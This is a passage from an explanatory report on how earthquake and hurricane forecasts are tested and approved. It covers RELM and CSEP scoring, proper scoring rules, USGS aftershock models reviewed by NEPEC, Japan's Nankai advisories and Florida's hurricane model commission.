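A perfect set of predictions scores 1, and random guesses score zero on average. Because some regions are more active than others, the researchers also scored random predictions weighted toward cells with more past earthquakes.

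A Molchan diagram needs the same allowance. Kossobokov's roulette wheel provides it by counting past earthquakes instead of square kilometres. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, point out that testing whether a result on the diagram is significant requires a reference model, and that a credible one is hard to specify.

### "Expect another" as a baseline

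Even a map weighted by past activity doesn't reflect how earthquakes tend to cluster in time. Yan Kagan accounted for this clustering in his evaluation of VAN by using an "automatic alarm", which predicts another earthquake nearby soon after every one above a certain size. Luen and Stark compare this to forecasting rain tomorrow whenever it rains today. That rule works fairly well without any meteorology, so a meteorologist's forecasts add little unless they beat it.

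Luen and Stark tested one version of their rule on a worldwide earthquake catalogue. After each earthquake of magnitude 5.5 or more, the rule predicted another of at least that size within 21 days and 50 km. From 2000 to 2004 there were 2,013 such earthquakes, and the rule predicted 320 of them, while its alarms covered at most 0.04% of space and time. Many of the 320 were ordinary aftershocks. When Luen and Stark stopped counting any earthquake that followed a larger one in the same place, 85 successes remained.

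They then applied a common test of significance. They kept the alarms and the earthquake locations fixed, shuffled the earthquake dates 1,000 times, and counted the successes each time. The highest count was 48. By the usual standard, the probability that the rule's success was due to luck was less than one in 1,000, although the rule's only information about the Earth is that earthquakes cluster.

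The test went wrong because shuffling the dates destroys the clusters. It also holds the alarms fixed, although different earthquakes would have led to different alarms. Luen and Stark recommend leaving the earthquakes as they happened and comparing how well the method and a simple rule predict them. For VAN, Stark had earlier proposed tossing a weighted coin after each earthquake to decide whether to declare an alarm. A judge can adjust how many alarms this rule produces by changing the coin's weight.

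The baseline can also affect whether a single success looks like chance. Wyss and Burford said they had predicted a magnitude 4.6 earthquake near Stone Canyon, California, about a year before it struck in May 1986, and put the probability of success by chance below 5%. Their calculation assumed that earthquakes were spread evenly across the study area and over time. Allowing for clusters could have changed the figure considerably.

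In more recent theoretical work, *How to quantify earthquake predictability?*, Zhuang and Sornette (2026) also conclude that forecasters can predict the timing and location of earthquakes mainly from clustering and from differences in activity between places. A forecaster who claims to have found another source of predictability therefore has to show that it adds information beyond those two.

### What a forecaster had to submit to RELM

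It is much easier to agree on tolerances before the earthquakes happen than afterward. In 2000, seismologists in California formed a working group on Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models (RELM), which invited forecasts in a single format for a five-year test. *Implications of the Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models test of earthquake forecasts* (Sachs, Lee and colleagues, 2012) sets out the rules.

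| Item | RELM's rule |
|---|---|
| Place | 7,682 cells of 0.1 by 0.1 degrees, about 11 km across, covering California and a margin around it |
| Magnitude | 41 bins, each 0.1 wide, from 4.95 up to a final bin for 8.95 and above |
| Forecast | The expected number of earthquakes in every bin of every cell, 314,962 numbers in all |
| Window | 1 January 2006 to 31 December 2010 |
| Data source | The online catalogue of the Advanced National Seismic System |
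| Aftershocks | Forecasters could include them, leave them out, or submit a forecast of each kind |

This format removes most of the disputes described so far. Every cell has its own expected number of earthquakes, so there is no dispute over how to count an earthquake just outside a predicted area. Forecasters also can't be vague about probability, because the expected numbers imply a probability for every possible outcome.

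The organisers set a low minimum magnitude so that enough earthquakes would occur for the test to produce a result. California could expect at least 20 earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more in five years, but only about two of magnitude 6 or more, according to *Results of the Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models (RELM) test of earthquake forecasts* (Lee, Turcotte and colleagues, 2011).

Forecasters had to submit everything by 1 January 2006 and could change nothing afterwards. Short-term forecasts are handled differently, because a forecast for tomorrow has to account for today's earthquakes. Modellers give their program to a testing centre, which runs it on the official catalogue to produce new probabilities each day. Nobody can alter the code once the centre has it.

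### From expected numbers to a score

To score a RELM forecast, a judge has to turn each expected number into a probability. If a forecaster expects λ earthquakes in a cell, and earthquakes follow a Poisson process, the probability of exactly *n* is

P(*n*) = λⁿ exp(−λ) / *n*!

For a cell with an expected number of 0.03, this gives a 97% probability of no earthquake and a 2.9% probability of one. The judge takes the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened in each cell, then adds these logarithms to get the log-likelihood. The log-likelihood is normally negative, and a value closer to zero means that the forecast gave the actual pattern of earthquakes a higher probability.

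The number test checks only the total number of earthquakes, not their locations. The judge adds up the expected numbers and rejects the forecast if the actual count falls in the most extreme 2.5% of outcomes at either end. Helmstetter and colleagues expected 35.4 earthquakes including aftershocks, so their forecast would pass with any count from about 24 to 48, and the region had 31. Ebel and colleagues expected 115, which was far too many, and in one of his forecasts Steven Ward expected only 8.

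Similar tests check location and magnitude. The judge uses the forecast to simulate many catalogues, calculates the log-likelihood of each, and checks whether the real catalogue's log-likelihood is consistent with theirs.

All these tests share the weakness of treating earthquakes as independent. But Lee and colleagues linked 16 of the other 30 earthquakes to a single one, the magnitude 7.2 El Mayor–Cucapah earthquake in northern Mexico in April 2010. A forecaster might therefore fail the number test because of one unusually productive aftershock sequence.

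To compare two forecasts, *A* and *B*, seismologists use the information gain per earthquake:

*I* = (1/*N*) Σ ln(λ_A / λ_B) − (*N*_A − *N*_B) / *N*

Here *N* is the number of earthquakes that occurred, *N*_A and *N*_B are the totals that the two forecasts expected, and the sum runs over the bins where the earthquakes fell. The first term rewards *A* for expecting more than *B* in the right places. The second takes that reward away if *A* simply expected more earthquakes everywhere. With equal totals, a gain of 0.5 means that *A*'s expected numbers were about 1.65 times as high as *B*'s, on average, where earthquakes occurred. (The average is a geometric one, since the formula uses logarithms.)

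### The RELM results

The RELM organisers reported their results in Zechar, Schorlemmer and colleagues (2013), *Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models I*. Helmstetter and colleagues had the best of the 17 forecasts, with or without aftershocks. They took the locations of earthquakes of magnitude 2 or more since 1981, smoothed them over the map, and expected larger earthquakes in the same places.

Others who scored the same forecasts did not always choose the same winner. The 31 earthquakes fell in 22 cells. To judge location alone, Lee and colleagues rescaled every forecast so that its expected number of active cells was 22, then tried three scores. The table also includes the totals the forecasters originally expected, taken from Sachs and colleagues.

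| Forecast | Earthquakes expected (31 occurred) | Active cells where it gave the highest probability | Average probability in active cells | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird and Liu | 55.9 | 3 | 1.5% | −126 |
| Ebel and colleagues | 114.8 | 1 | 1.5% | −123 |
| Helmstetter and colleagues | 35.4 | 4 | 2.8% | −114 |
| Holliday and colleagues | 30.0 | 8 | 2.5% | −123 |
| Wiemer and Schorlemmer | 23.7 | 6 | 2.7% | −129 |

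The best forecasts did about ten times better than a forecaster with no information, who would have given every cell 0.29%. Holliday and colleagues won on the number of highest probabilities, and Helmstetter and colleagues won on the other two scores. When Sachs and colleagues counted magnitude bins as well as cells, Wiemer and Schorlemmer won on both the number of highest probabilities and the average.

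Wiemer and Schorlemmer did so badly on log-likelihood largely because of one earthquake. In June 2007 a magnitude 5.0 earthquake struck off northern California, in a cell where their rescaled forecast gave a chance of about one in six million. Helmstetter and colleagues had given that cell about one in 440. This difference accounted for 9.6 units of log-likelihood, nearly two-thirds of the gap between the two forecasts' scores. Sachs and colleagues regard the size of the penalty for such an error as a matter of choice. An official who had relied on the forecast to rule out an earthquake there would probably want a large penalty.

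Holliday and colleagues' forecast was effectively a set of alarms. It gave the same high probability to 637 "hot spot" cells, 8.3% of the total, and much lower probabilities to the rest. According to the published table, 24 of the 31 earthquakes fell in hot spots, although the paper's text gives 23. By the table's count, the forecast missed 23% of the earthquakes with 8.3% of cells under alarm, which is an excellent result on a Molchan diagram that counts cells equally. But the other forecasters had also concentrated on California's active areas, and most of the hot spots' advantage over random cells could come from knowing where those areas are.

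### What happened when the test continued

RELM's successor, the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), extended this kind of test to other regions. It began an experiment in Italy in August 2009. *Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts* (2010) reports eighteen forecasts in the first round. Modellers in Japan submitted 91 forecasts in 2009, covering periods from one day to three years.

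*Prospective and retrospective evaluation of five-year earthquake forecast models for California* (Strader, Schneider and Schorlemmer, 2017) describes the rules at CSEP's testing centres. The earthquake data come from an authoritative source independent of the modellers. The centres keep the original data, so later revisions to a catalogue can't change a result, and they document their code so that others can repeat a test.

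Strader and colleagues also tested the RELM main-shock forecasts against another five years of earthquakes, from 2011 to 2015. There were only 12 main shocks, compared with 17 in the first period, and eleven of the forecasts now failed the number test because they had predicted too many. Even Helmstetter and colleagues' forecast failed it, though it still passed the location test. Two models the USGS developed for official hazard maps passed every test in both periods. But they predicted too few earthquakes when Strader and colleagues checked them against the 40 years from 1967, so passing for five years does not guarantee accuracy over several decades.

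Other modellers tried to improve on Helmstetter and colleagues' winning RELM forecast by combining it with its rivals. They fitted 16 hybrids to the earthquakes of 2006 to 2010, and several showed significant gains over the original. One that added measurements of how the ground was deforming in southern California gained more than 0.5 per earthquake. Bayona, Savran and colleagues then tested the hybrids on the 40 target earthquakes of 2011 to 2020 in *Prospective evaluation of multiplicative hybrid earthquake forecasting models in California* (2022), and found that none was significantly better than the original forecast.

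The gains did not last, even though the modellers had applied a penalty for the parameters they fitted. Bayona and colleagues suspect that the best way of combining the models changes over time. This is the strongest practical reason for prospective tests, in which forecasts are registered before the events happen. Retrospective tests, which use earthquakes the modellers already know about, can only rule out bad models.

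Prospective tests are slow, so researchers often compromise with pseudo-prospective tests. They hide everything after a certain date from the model, forecast the next period, and repeat. *Design and Implementation of a 25-Yr Pseudoprospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in China* (2025) does this for each of the 288 months from January 2000 to December 2023. For each month, the researchers refit their models to the earlier earthquakes and simulate 100,000 catalogues. The forecast probability of a given number of earthquakes in an area is the share of catalogues that contain that number there. The researchers repeat this at six scales, from triangles of 195 square km to the whole region of 780,000 square km.

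CSEP's own short-term tests also use simulated catalogues, usually for one day at a time. *EarthquakeNPP* (2024) explains that this lets modellers enter programs that can simulate earthquakes but can't output a probability directly. It also avoids the Poisson assumption, because a simulated catalogue can contain clusters. But if an outcome appears in none of the 100,000 catalogues, its estimated probability is zero and the logarithm of that probability is minus infinity, so the tester needs a rule for such cases beforehand.

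Strader and colleagues warn that pseudo-prospective tests can still mislead. The program is not given data on the later earthquakes, but the people who designed it usually know about them and may have built in that knowledge without noticing. The Chinese experiment can show much sooner than a real test could which of several models did better over 24 years, but only new earthquakes can show whether the advantage will last.

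### What makes a score proper

The same scoring problem arises for any forecast of a yes-or-no event. Suppose a forecaster gives it a probability *p*, and let *x* be 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The two most common scores are

Brier score = (*p* − *x*)²

Log score = ln *p* if the event happens, ln(1 − *p*) if it doesn't

A lower Brier score is better, while a log score is better the closer it is to zero. (Serafini and colleagues double the Brier score and reverse its sign, which leaves the ranking unchanged.)

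For example, on Ellsworth's lower rate, the M8 alarm for California implied a 52% chance of a large earthquake within five years, compared with a baseline of 13%.

| | 52% forecast | 13% baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Log score, no earthquake | −0.73 | −0.14 |
| Log score, earthquake | −0.65 | −2.04 |
| Brier score, no earthquake | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Brier score, earthquake | 0.23 | 0.76 |

No earthquake came, so the baseline scored better on both measures. The baseline had given a quiet five years a probability of 87% and the forecast had given it 48%, so the outcome favoured the baseline by 1.8 to one. An earthquake would have favoured the forecast by four to one. The log scores differ by 0.59, which is the natural logarithm of 1.8. For a series of independent forecasts, adding the log-score differences and taking the exponential of the sum gives the strength of the evidence from the whole record.

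A scoring rule is proper if forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they believe. It is easy to invent a rule that rewards exaggeration instead. Suppose a judge awards *p* points if the event happens and 1 − *p* if it doesn't, where *p* is the stated probability. A forecaster who believes the chance is 60% can expect 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points by saying so, but 0.60 by claiming the event is certain.

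The log score doesn't have this fault. If the true probability is *q*, a forecaster who states *p* can expect

*q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*)

The slope of this expression is *q*/*p* − (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), which is zero only at the maximum, where *p* equals *q*. A similar calculation shows that the Brier score is also proper.

Two proper scores can still rank a pair of wrong forecasts differently. The Brier score depends on the absolute difference between probabilities, and the log score on their ratio. Serafini and colleagues consider an event with a true probability of 0.1%, close to one estimate for a strong earthquake near L'Aquila, Italy, in the days before the 2009 disaster. On average, a forecaster who says the earthquake is impossible gets a better Brier score than one who gives it a probability above 0.2%. The first forecaster's average log score is minus infinity, the worst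 possible. The log score seems the better choice for rare disasters, where false reassurance can lead to deaths.

### How the gambling score fails

CSEP experiments also used a third score, the parimutuel gambling score, which works like a betting pool. Each forecaster divides one unit of money between "earthquake" and "no earthquake" in proportion to the stated probabilities. Those who put money on the actual outcome share the whole pool. If the average of all the stated probabilities is *m*, a forecaster's profit is

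*p*/*m* − 1 if the earthquake happens

(1 − *p*)/(1 − *m*) − 1 if it doesn't

The score had practical attractions. It needs no separate baseline, and it can handle forecasters who leave some cells blank, as several did in RELM. But Serafini and colleagues proved that with three or more forecasters it isn't proper. The expected profit is

(*p* − *m*)(*q* − *m*) / [*m*(1 − *m*)]

where *q* is again the true probability. This is positive for anyone on the same side of the average as the truth, and it grows with distance from the average, even beyond the truth.

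Suppose the true probability is 10% and three forecasters state 5%, 10% and 30%, for an average of 15%. The forecaster who said 10% was exactly right and can expect a profit of 0.02. But the one who said 5% can expect twice as much, because the forecaster who said 30% has put too much money into the pool, and most of it goes to the opponent whose forecast is furthest from 30%.

With two forecasters, the score is proper. Testers can still misuse it by pairing each forecaster with the same reference model and ranking the profits. Serafini and colleagues give an example with 10,000 cells, where one forecaster assigns each cell the true probability of 0.1%, a rival assigns a third of that, and the reference model assigns five times the true value. The test has a 33% chance of favoring the rival and less than one chance in 10,000 of favoring the correct forecast. Officials who chose a model from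 such a ranking would usually have no sign that anything was wrong.

### How many forecasts it takes

A proper score favours the better forecast on average, but a short record can easily favour the worse one. Suppose a new method says 60% each time, the baseline says 30%, and the method is right. The average gain in log score per forecast is then

0.6 × ln(0.6/0.3) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.7) = 0.416 − 0.224 = 0.19

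Zhuang and Sornette use the same quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, to define how much anyone could gain by knowing the true process behind earthquakes. Evidence of 20 to one in favour of the method requires a total gain of ln 20, or about 3.0. At a gain of 0.19 each, that takes about 16 independent forecasts.

The figure of 16 forecasts is an average. By the binomial formula, the method would have reached 20 to one after 16 forecasts in about 53% of cases, and it would need more than 40 to have a 90% chance of reaching it. A smaller improvement takes far more forecasts to detect. If the method gives 35% instead of 60%, and that is again the correct probability, the average gain falls to 0.006 and the number of forecasts needed rises to about 520.

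Forecasts of rare events are even harder to compare. In another calculation by Serafini and colleagues, one forecast gives each of 10,000 cells a 0.1% probability and the other gives a third of that. At the usual level of confidence, the test is inconclusive if anywhere from 2 to 12 cells are active. The expected number under the first forecast is 10, so even if that forecast is exactly right, the test will be inconclusive nearly four times in five.

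The forecasts also have to be independent. Sixteen forecasts for the same aftershock sequence would count as far fewer than sixteen independent ones. A forecaster who issued one five-year forecast at a time for California would need 80 years to complete sixteen. RELM got a result in five years by using thousands of cells and counting moderate earthquakes (29 of the 31 were below magnitude 6). Sachs and colleagues doubt that the result applies to the largest earthquakes, because those tend to strike on mapped faults, some of which, including the San Andreas, have few small earthquakes to smooth.

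## Models approved for official use: aftershock forecasts and hurricane losses

Even RELM took five years to produce a result, but after a damaging earthquake, rescue teams and engineers have to decide within hours whether to enter cracked buildings. An authority that wants to help them must choose a forecasting model long before anyone can finish testing it. The USGS has this problem with aftershocks, and Florida has a slower version of it with hurricanes, because insurers set premiums now for storms that may not come for decades. Both have expert panels review a method before officials or insurers use it repeatedly.

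### The aftershock formula

Paul Reasenberg and Lucile Jones published the standard American formula for aftershocks in 1989. van der Elst, Field and colleagues (2018), in *What's new and what's next in aftershock forecasting*, list its three ingredients. Omori's law describes how aftershocks become less frequent with time. A second rule makes larger main shocks produce more aftershocks, and the Gutenberg–Richter relation gives the proportion of small earthquakes to large ones. Together they give the daily rate of aftershocks of magnitude *M* or more, *t* days after a main shock of magnitude *M*ₘ:

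λ(*t*) = 10^(*a* + *b*(*M*ₘ − *M*)) × (*t* + *c*)^(−*p*)

Here *a* measures how productive the sequence is, *b* sets how quickly the number of aftershocks falls as magnitude rises, *p* sets how quickly the aftershock rate falls with time, and *c* is a small delay that keeps the rate finite at the start. Reasenberg and Jones's generic values for California are *a* = −1.67, *b* = 0.91, *p* = 1.08 and *c* = 0.05.

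Suppose that a magnitude 6 earthquake has just struck and a city wants to know the chance of an aftershock of magnitude 5 or more within a week. The first factor is 10^(−1.67 + 0.91), or 0.174. Adding up the second factor over seven days gives

(0.05^(−0.08) − 7.05^(−0.08)) / 0.08 = 5.19

Multiplying the two gives 0.90 expected aftershocks. By the Poisson formula, the probability of at least one is 1 − exp(−0.90), or 59%. This probability depends heavily on when the week starts.

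| Start of the seven days | Expected aftershocks of magnitude 5 or more | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| At the main shock | 0.90 | 59% |
| 20 minutes later | 0.85 | 57% |
| One day later | 0.33 | 28% |
| One week later | 0.10 | 9.5% |
| 30 days later | 0.03 | 2.7% |

About two-thirds of the aftershocks expected in the first week fall on the first day, so the 59% figure is badly out of date by the next morning.

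The formula also covers earthquakes as large as the main shock or larger. It gives a 10.5% chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6 or more in the first week. This is about twice the 5% chance that California's foreshock plan is based on, although that figure covers only five days and earthquakes within 10 km.

Generic values describe an average sequence, but real sequences vary widely. If this sequence were twice as productive as the average, the chance of a magnitude 5 aftershock in the first week would be 84%, and if it were half as productive, 36%. The USGS therefore adjusts the parameters as aftershocks arrive. It has also revised the starting values. *Aftershock Forecasts Following the M6.4 and M7.1 Ridgecrest, California Earthquakes* (2020), a conference abstract on the July 2019 earthquakes, mentions new regional parameters for California.

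### What a USGS forecast states

The agency's *Guide to Communicating Aftershock Forecasts* (2025) describes what the published forecast contains. A table gives the chance of at least one aftershock above each of several magnitudes in the next day, week, month and year. Where more than one is likely, the table instead gives the expected number, with a range. A circle on a map marks the area covered. Sometimes the USGS adds three scenarios, one of which must happen. They range from the most likely (only smaller aftershocks) to the least likely (a much larger earthquake).

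Aftershock forecasting at USGS is mostly automatic. According to the agency's *An interactive viewer to improve operational aftershock forecasts*, the first forecast comes about 20 minutes after most American earthquakes above magnitude 5. Under its 2021 schedule, USGS uses generic parameters for the first two hours, then combines them with estimates from the sequence. The schedule has 75 forecasts, the last on day 365. The agency may also issue forecasts for earthquakes in other countries when its damage model estimates more than 100 deaths.

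Aftershock forecasts therefore meet most of the seven-item checklist before the first one is issued. The event, area, time window and probability are explicit, the formula is public, and the parameters change by a rule, which Jackson's standards allow. Manual intervention is harder to reconcile with those standards. The USGS says some sequences need it to keep the forecasts accurate, and it may well be right, but anyone evaluating the forecasts would have to know when an analyst intervened and what the automatic forecast would have been.

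The guide does not list a baseline among a forecast's usual contents. Without one, someone who reads that the chance of a magnitude 5 earthquake next week is 3% can't tell whether that is ten times the area's normal level or the same as it.

### NEPEC's advice on which model to use

The Reasenberg–Jones formula attributes every aftershock to the main shock. Its main rival, the Epidemic-Type Aftershock Sequence (ETAS) model, lets every earthquake trigger others. In its basic form the rate is

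λ(*t*) = μ + Σ *K* × 10^(α(*M*ᵢ − *M*₀)) × (*t* − *t*ᵢ + *c*)^(−*p*)

where the sum runs over all earlier earthquakes, *M*ᵢ and *t*ᵢ are their magnitudes and times, *M*₀ is the smallest magnitude counted, and *K* and α control how many aftershocks each one produces. The constant μ is the background rate, so an ETAS forecast fades into the long-term hazard instead of towards zero.

In December 2015 NEPEC told the USGS it was convinced that some version of ETAS would be an improvement, but it wanted working code and a demonstration that ETAS performed better before the agency replaced the old method. NEPEC's *Letter Report to the USGS Earthquake Hazards Program* (2017) quotes this advice and says the council had since seen the demonstration and was impressed by it.

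NEPEC nevertheless told the USGS to go ahead with the older formula. Lack of stable funding for a programmer had already delayed the system, and waiting for the ETAS version would have derailed the project. The software for the older formula was nearly finished, and the agency could easily swap the models later. The advice was sensible, since a usable forecast from the second-best model helps more people than a better one that nobody can run. But it shows that a panel can approve a model for official use without thinking it the best available.

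The council also wanted the USGS to issue forecasts continuously, not only after a large earthquake. In the months before the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, many small earthquakes shook the area, but none was large enough to trigger an aftershock forecast under a typical threshold. A continuous system would have covered that period. It would also spare officials from deciding where a sequence begins and ends, and give them practice with the forecasts before an emergency.

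A third model, UCERF3-ETAS, adds California's mapped faults, so small earthquakes close to a major fault raise the forecast probability of a very large one. A model without faults would miss this increase. In 2015 NEPEC called the approach intriguing but said it needed much more testing. By 2017 the council was willing to let the USGS use the model case by case, after earthquakes that were large or near major faults. It admitted that it was hard to test whether the model was more accurate, as claimed. It relied partly on comparisons between real and simulated earthquake catalogues, which had shown no troubling differences.

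NEPEC also worried about how the public would react if the USGS released one forecast and then a much higher probability of a great earthquake from a different model. The state's council might also interpret the same output differently, leaving two authorities with competing messages. NEPEC suggested publishing ranges and moving towards formally combining models.

The USGS soon had a reason to use this permission. *Operational earthquake forecasting during the 2019 Ridgecrest, California, earthquake sequence* (2020) reports that simulations were running within 33 minutes of the first large shock on 4 July 2019. The Southern California Earthquake Center's *Operational aftershock forecasting during the Ridgecrest sequence* says that scientists and the public were particularly worried about a large rupture on the nearby Garlock fault, and only this model could estimate the probability of that.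 The centre's chart shows the model's probability falling from 3.2% just after the magnitude 7.1 earthquake to 0.044% by the following June, compared with a long-term level of 0.015%. The initial probability was thus more than 200 times the long-term level, although by far the most likely outcome was still that no such rupture would happen.

That September the USGS asked the council to clarify its advice. According to the USGS record of meetings, the agency wanted to know whether UCERF3-ETAS and a version of ETAS that produces maps could only inform its statements or could also be the basis for published numbers. NEPEC replied with recommendations in November 2019. The next year, a swarm of earthquakes began near the southern end of the San Andreas fault, and the agency needed advice on particular models so quickly that it called a meeting without the usual public notice. The resulting recommendations,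 from October 2020, cover the use of particular models in swarms as well as aftershock sequences.

A panel that meets by telephone while earthquakes are still occurring can do little more than choose among models it already knows. The panel could answer quickly because of the slower work done in 2015 and 2017.

### How the forecasts have performed

Schneider, Barall and colleagues (2025), in *User-Centered Evaluation of the Performance of U.S. Geological Survey Aftershock Forecasts*, note that researchers had evaluated the forecasts the USGS has issued for only a few key sequences. One was the 2020 sequence in southwest Puerto Rico, for which the USGS released an ETAS forecast to the public. van der Elst, Michael and Hardebeck (2021), in *A Prospective Evaluation of a Publicly Released ETAS Aftershock Forecast*, found that it did reasonably well. But its parameters seemed to drift, possibly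 because seismologists had changed the instrument network and the catalogue in response to the earthquake. Such changes could confound even a good model, since a new instrument can make a sequence look more active than it is.

Schneider and colleagues wanted a more systematic check. They simulated ten aftershock sequences for each of three main shocks, of magnitude 6, 7 and 8, and ran the forecasting system on them with different settings. Their main measure was the continuous ranked probability score,

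∫ (*F*(*x*) − *H*(*x*))² d*x*

where *F*(*x*) is the forecast probability of *x* aftershocks or fewer, and *H*(*x*) is 0 below the number that occurred and 1 from that number upwards. It extends the Brier score from a yes-or-no event to a count, and lower is better.

Forecasts with parameters updated from the aftershock sequence were more accurate and had narrower ranges than those with generic values, but they tended to underpredict more when they missed. The researchers point out that how much this matters depends on the user. A search team may prefer forecasts that never underpredict aftershocks, while engineers who delay inspections until the danger passes lose time if a forecast predicts too many.

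Because the test used simulated earthquakes, it can show which settings recover a known pattern, but not whether real aftershocks follow that pattern. For example, forecasts did slightly better when they estimated the main shock's productivity separately from that of its aftershocks, but the simulator was built with the same separation. The team plans to move on to real sequences, including Ridgecrest, and compare the results with what the USGS published.

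The switch to ETAS has been slow. Hardebeck and Schneider (2025) still described the ETAS system as a prototype in an April 2025 abstract, *Evaluating the Forecasting Performance of U.S. Geological Survey Aftershock Forecasts*, more than seven years after NEPEC accepted the evidence that ETAS was better. In *Evaluation of 10 Years of UCERF3-ETAS Next-day Forecasts*, Serafini, Werner and colleagues (2025) have also returned to the fault-based model and are testing it against Californian earthquakes from 2008 to 2018, before the USGS first used it in an emergency.

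### The commission after L'Aquila

After the L'Aquila earthquake killed more than 300 people, Italy's civil protection department appointed an international commission, chaired by Thomas Jordan, to review short-term forecasting and advise on its use. *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Jordan, Chen and colleagues, 2011) contains the commission's findings and guidelines.

The commission found no precursor that could reliably signal a large earthquake, and it put its weight on probabilities from models of clustering. It asked that a forecasting method for public use meet three conditions, which it borrowed from weather forecasting:

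1. Quality: the stated probabilities agree with how often the events occur, and the method improves on a simpler forecast.
2. Consistency: forecasts for different areas and periods are compatible, so that tomorrow's probability does not contradict the thirty-year hazard map.
3. Value: someone can make better decisions with the forecast than without it.

The commission wanted scientists to test each method on past data and on new earthquakes, and to keep testing it for as long as officials used it. It recommended CSEP's testing centres for this. It also wanted an independent panel that reported directly to the head of civil protection, and protocols that set in advance what action to take at each probability.

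Continuous testing is the most important of these rules because it lets an authority start using a model on incomplete evidence and revisit that decision later. Such testing is easily delayed, as the USGS example shows: the agency publishes forecasts on a fixed schedule, but an overall score for them was still only planned in 2025.

Even a model that passed every test might be of little use. Field, Jordan and colleagues (2015) acknowledge in *The Potential Uses of Operational Earthquake Forecasting* that other scientists had questioned whether such forecasts help anyone. Kelin Wang and Garry Rogers argued in the title of a 2014 paper that earthquake preparedness should not fluctuate on a daily or weekly basis. They have a point about buildings, since nobody can strengthen a school in a week. The objection is weaker for cheap, temporary steps that suit short-term forecasts, such as postponing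 an inspection or moving fire engines out of an old garage.

### Japan's fixed week

Japan has gone further than the commission in deciding its response in advance. The Nankai Trough, off the country's southern coast, produces earthquakes above magnitude 8, sometimes in pairs separated by hours or years. Since 2019, the Japan Meteorological Agency has had to consult a standing panel of experts whenever an earthquake of magnitude 6.8 or more occurs in the monitored area or there is unusual slow slip on the plate boundary.

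| What the panel finds | What follows |
|---|---|
| Moment magnitude 8.0 or more on the plate boundary | An alert. People who could not escape a tsunami in time leave for a week |
| Moment magnitude of at least 7.0 but below 8.0 | An advisory. People check their preparations and stay ready to leave for a week |
| Unusual slow slip | An advisory for about as long as the slip lasted |
| None of these | The agency closes the review |

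The agency issued its first advisory on 8 August 2024, after an earthquake of moment magnitude 7.0 off Miyazaki. It explained that of 1,437 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more worldwide, six (about 0.4%) had been followed within a week by a nearby earthquake of magnitude 8 or more. The official long-term estimate at the time was a 70 to 80% chance of a great Nankai earthquake within 30 years. If such earthquakes followed a Poisson process, the chance in an ordinary week would be a little under 0.1%, so the probability gain was about four or five. No great earthquake occurred, and the government lifted its call for special attention on 15 August.

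In January 2025 another earthquake in the same sea triggered a review. The panel estimated the earthquake's moment magnitude at 6.7, below the threshold, and the agency closed the review the same night. Because the threshold was already public, nobody had to defend the decision as a judgement about how serious the risk was.

Fixed rules like this avoid the kind of arguments there were over Brady's dates and the end of the M8 alarm. The chance of a second earthquake falls gradually, as in the aftershock table above, so the one-week cutoff has no special scientific meaning. Japanese planners chose it partly because they judged that people could not keep up the extra precautions for much longer.

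### How Florida approves a hurricane model

Florida's legislature set up the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology in 1995, after insurers had begun to base their rates on computer simulations that regulators could not easily judge. One purpose of the statute, *Fla. Stat. 627.0628*, is to resolve "conflicts among actuarial professionals." The models simulate many thousands of years of hurricanes, calculate the wind at each insured building, and convert the wind into damage and the damage into claims. Insurers mainly use two results, the average annual loss and the probable maximum loss, which is the loss that has a stated small chance of being exceeded in a year.

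The commission publishes its requirements before modellers submit anything, and revises them every odd-numbered year. The *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025) contains the current set, adopted on 28 October 2025. Its 38 standards fall into six groups: general matters, meteorology, statistics, the vulnerability of buildings, actuarial calculations and software. One standard covers the use of artificial intelligence, and another covers AI-based software engineering. The models in use today passed under the previous set, from 2023.

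A modelling firm first names the exact version it wants approved and answers a long list of questions about it. Reviewers send back anything incomplete. When Impact Forecasting (2024) submitted a flood model under the commission's parallel process, the reviewers objected that it had left out a map for one hurricane and had not said which distribution of the Pearson family it used. The firm added the map and specified the log-Pearson type III. Without the name of the distribution, nobody could repeat the calculation, and the choice of distribution can greatly change the estimate for rare floods.

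The standards also require sensitivity and uncertainty tests. The modeller takes hypothetical hurricanes of categories 1, 3 and 5, varies inputs such as storm size and speed, and reports how much each input changes the expected loss. The uncertainty test measures how much the spread of results would shrink if an input were known exactly. If most of the spread comes from one doubtful input, reviewers can examine that input closely. Under the commission's principles, they should concentrate on the parts of a model that produce the most variation.

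Then a team of specialists visits the firm. The commission currently lists eleven, in meteorology, statistics, engineering, actuarial science and computing. The *Verisk Professional Team Report* (2025) records a visit to Verisk on 24–27 March 2025, with a further session on 3 April, to examine version 3.0.0 of its American hurricane model. The visit lets the team inspect trade secrets without taking them away. Commission members may discuss those secrets in closed meetings, but they must vote in public, one by one, with a court reporter recording the proceedings. Members may not contact the modellers directly outside the on-site visits.

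The commission accepted Verisk's model on 12 June 2025, but only for a named version of its software platform. When Verisk moved the same model to the platform's next version, it had to certify the change, and Martin (2025), the acting chair, confirmed in a letter a week later that the two were "functionally equivalent". The commission's list of *Models Currently Determined Acceptable under the 2023 Hurricane Standards* (2026), revised on 12 August, has thirteen entries for one Moody's model, nearly all for successive platform updates.

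Every hurricane model on that list expires on 1 November 2027. Insurers may use an expired model in rate filings for another 120 days. They may never adjust an accepted model for their own purposes. In June 2025 Insurance Journal counted seven organisations with accepted models. The list now has six. Applied Research Associates, which had passed every set of standards from 1999 to 2021, is no longer on it.

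NEPEC endorsed the Parkfield forecast without any of these procedures. An approval like Florida's would have covered only one version of the forecast, with one margin of error, and would have expired unless Bakun and Lindh had defended the forecast again.

### Reviewing a model that events can't settle

The commission has to work this way because hurricanes will not test the most important outputs in time. Suppose a model gives a loss that an insurer should exceed once in 100 years, and the true frequency is once in 50. That is a serious error, since the insurer may hold far too little money. In ten years the chance of at least one such loss is about 10% if the model is right and 18% if it is wrong, so a quiet decade says almost nothing. By the same calculation used above for the log score, the average gain in evidence is

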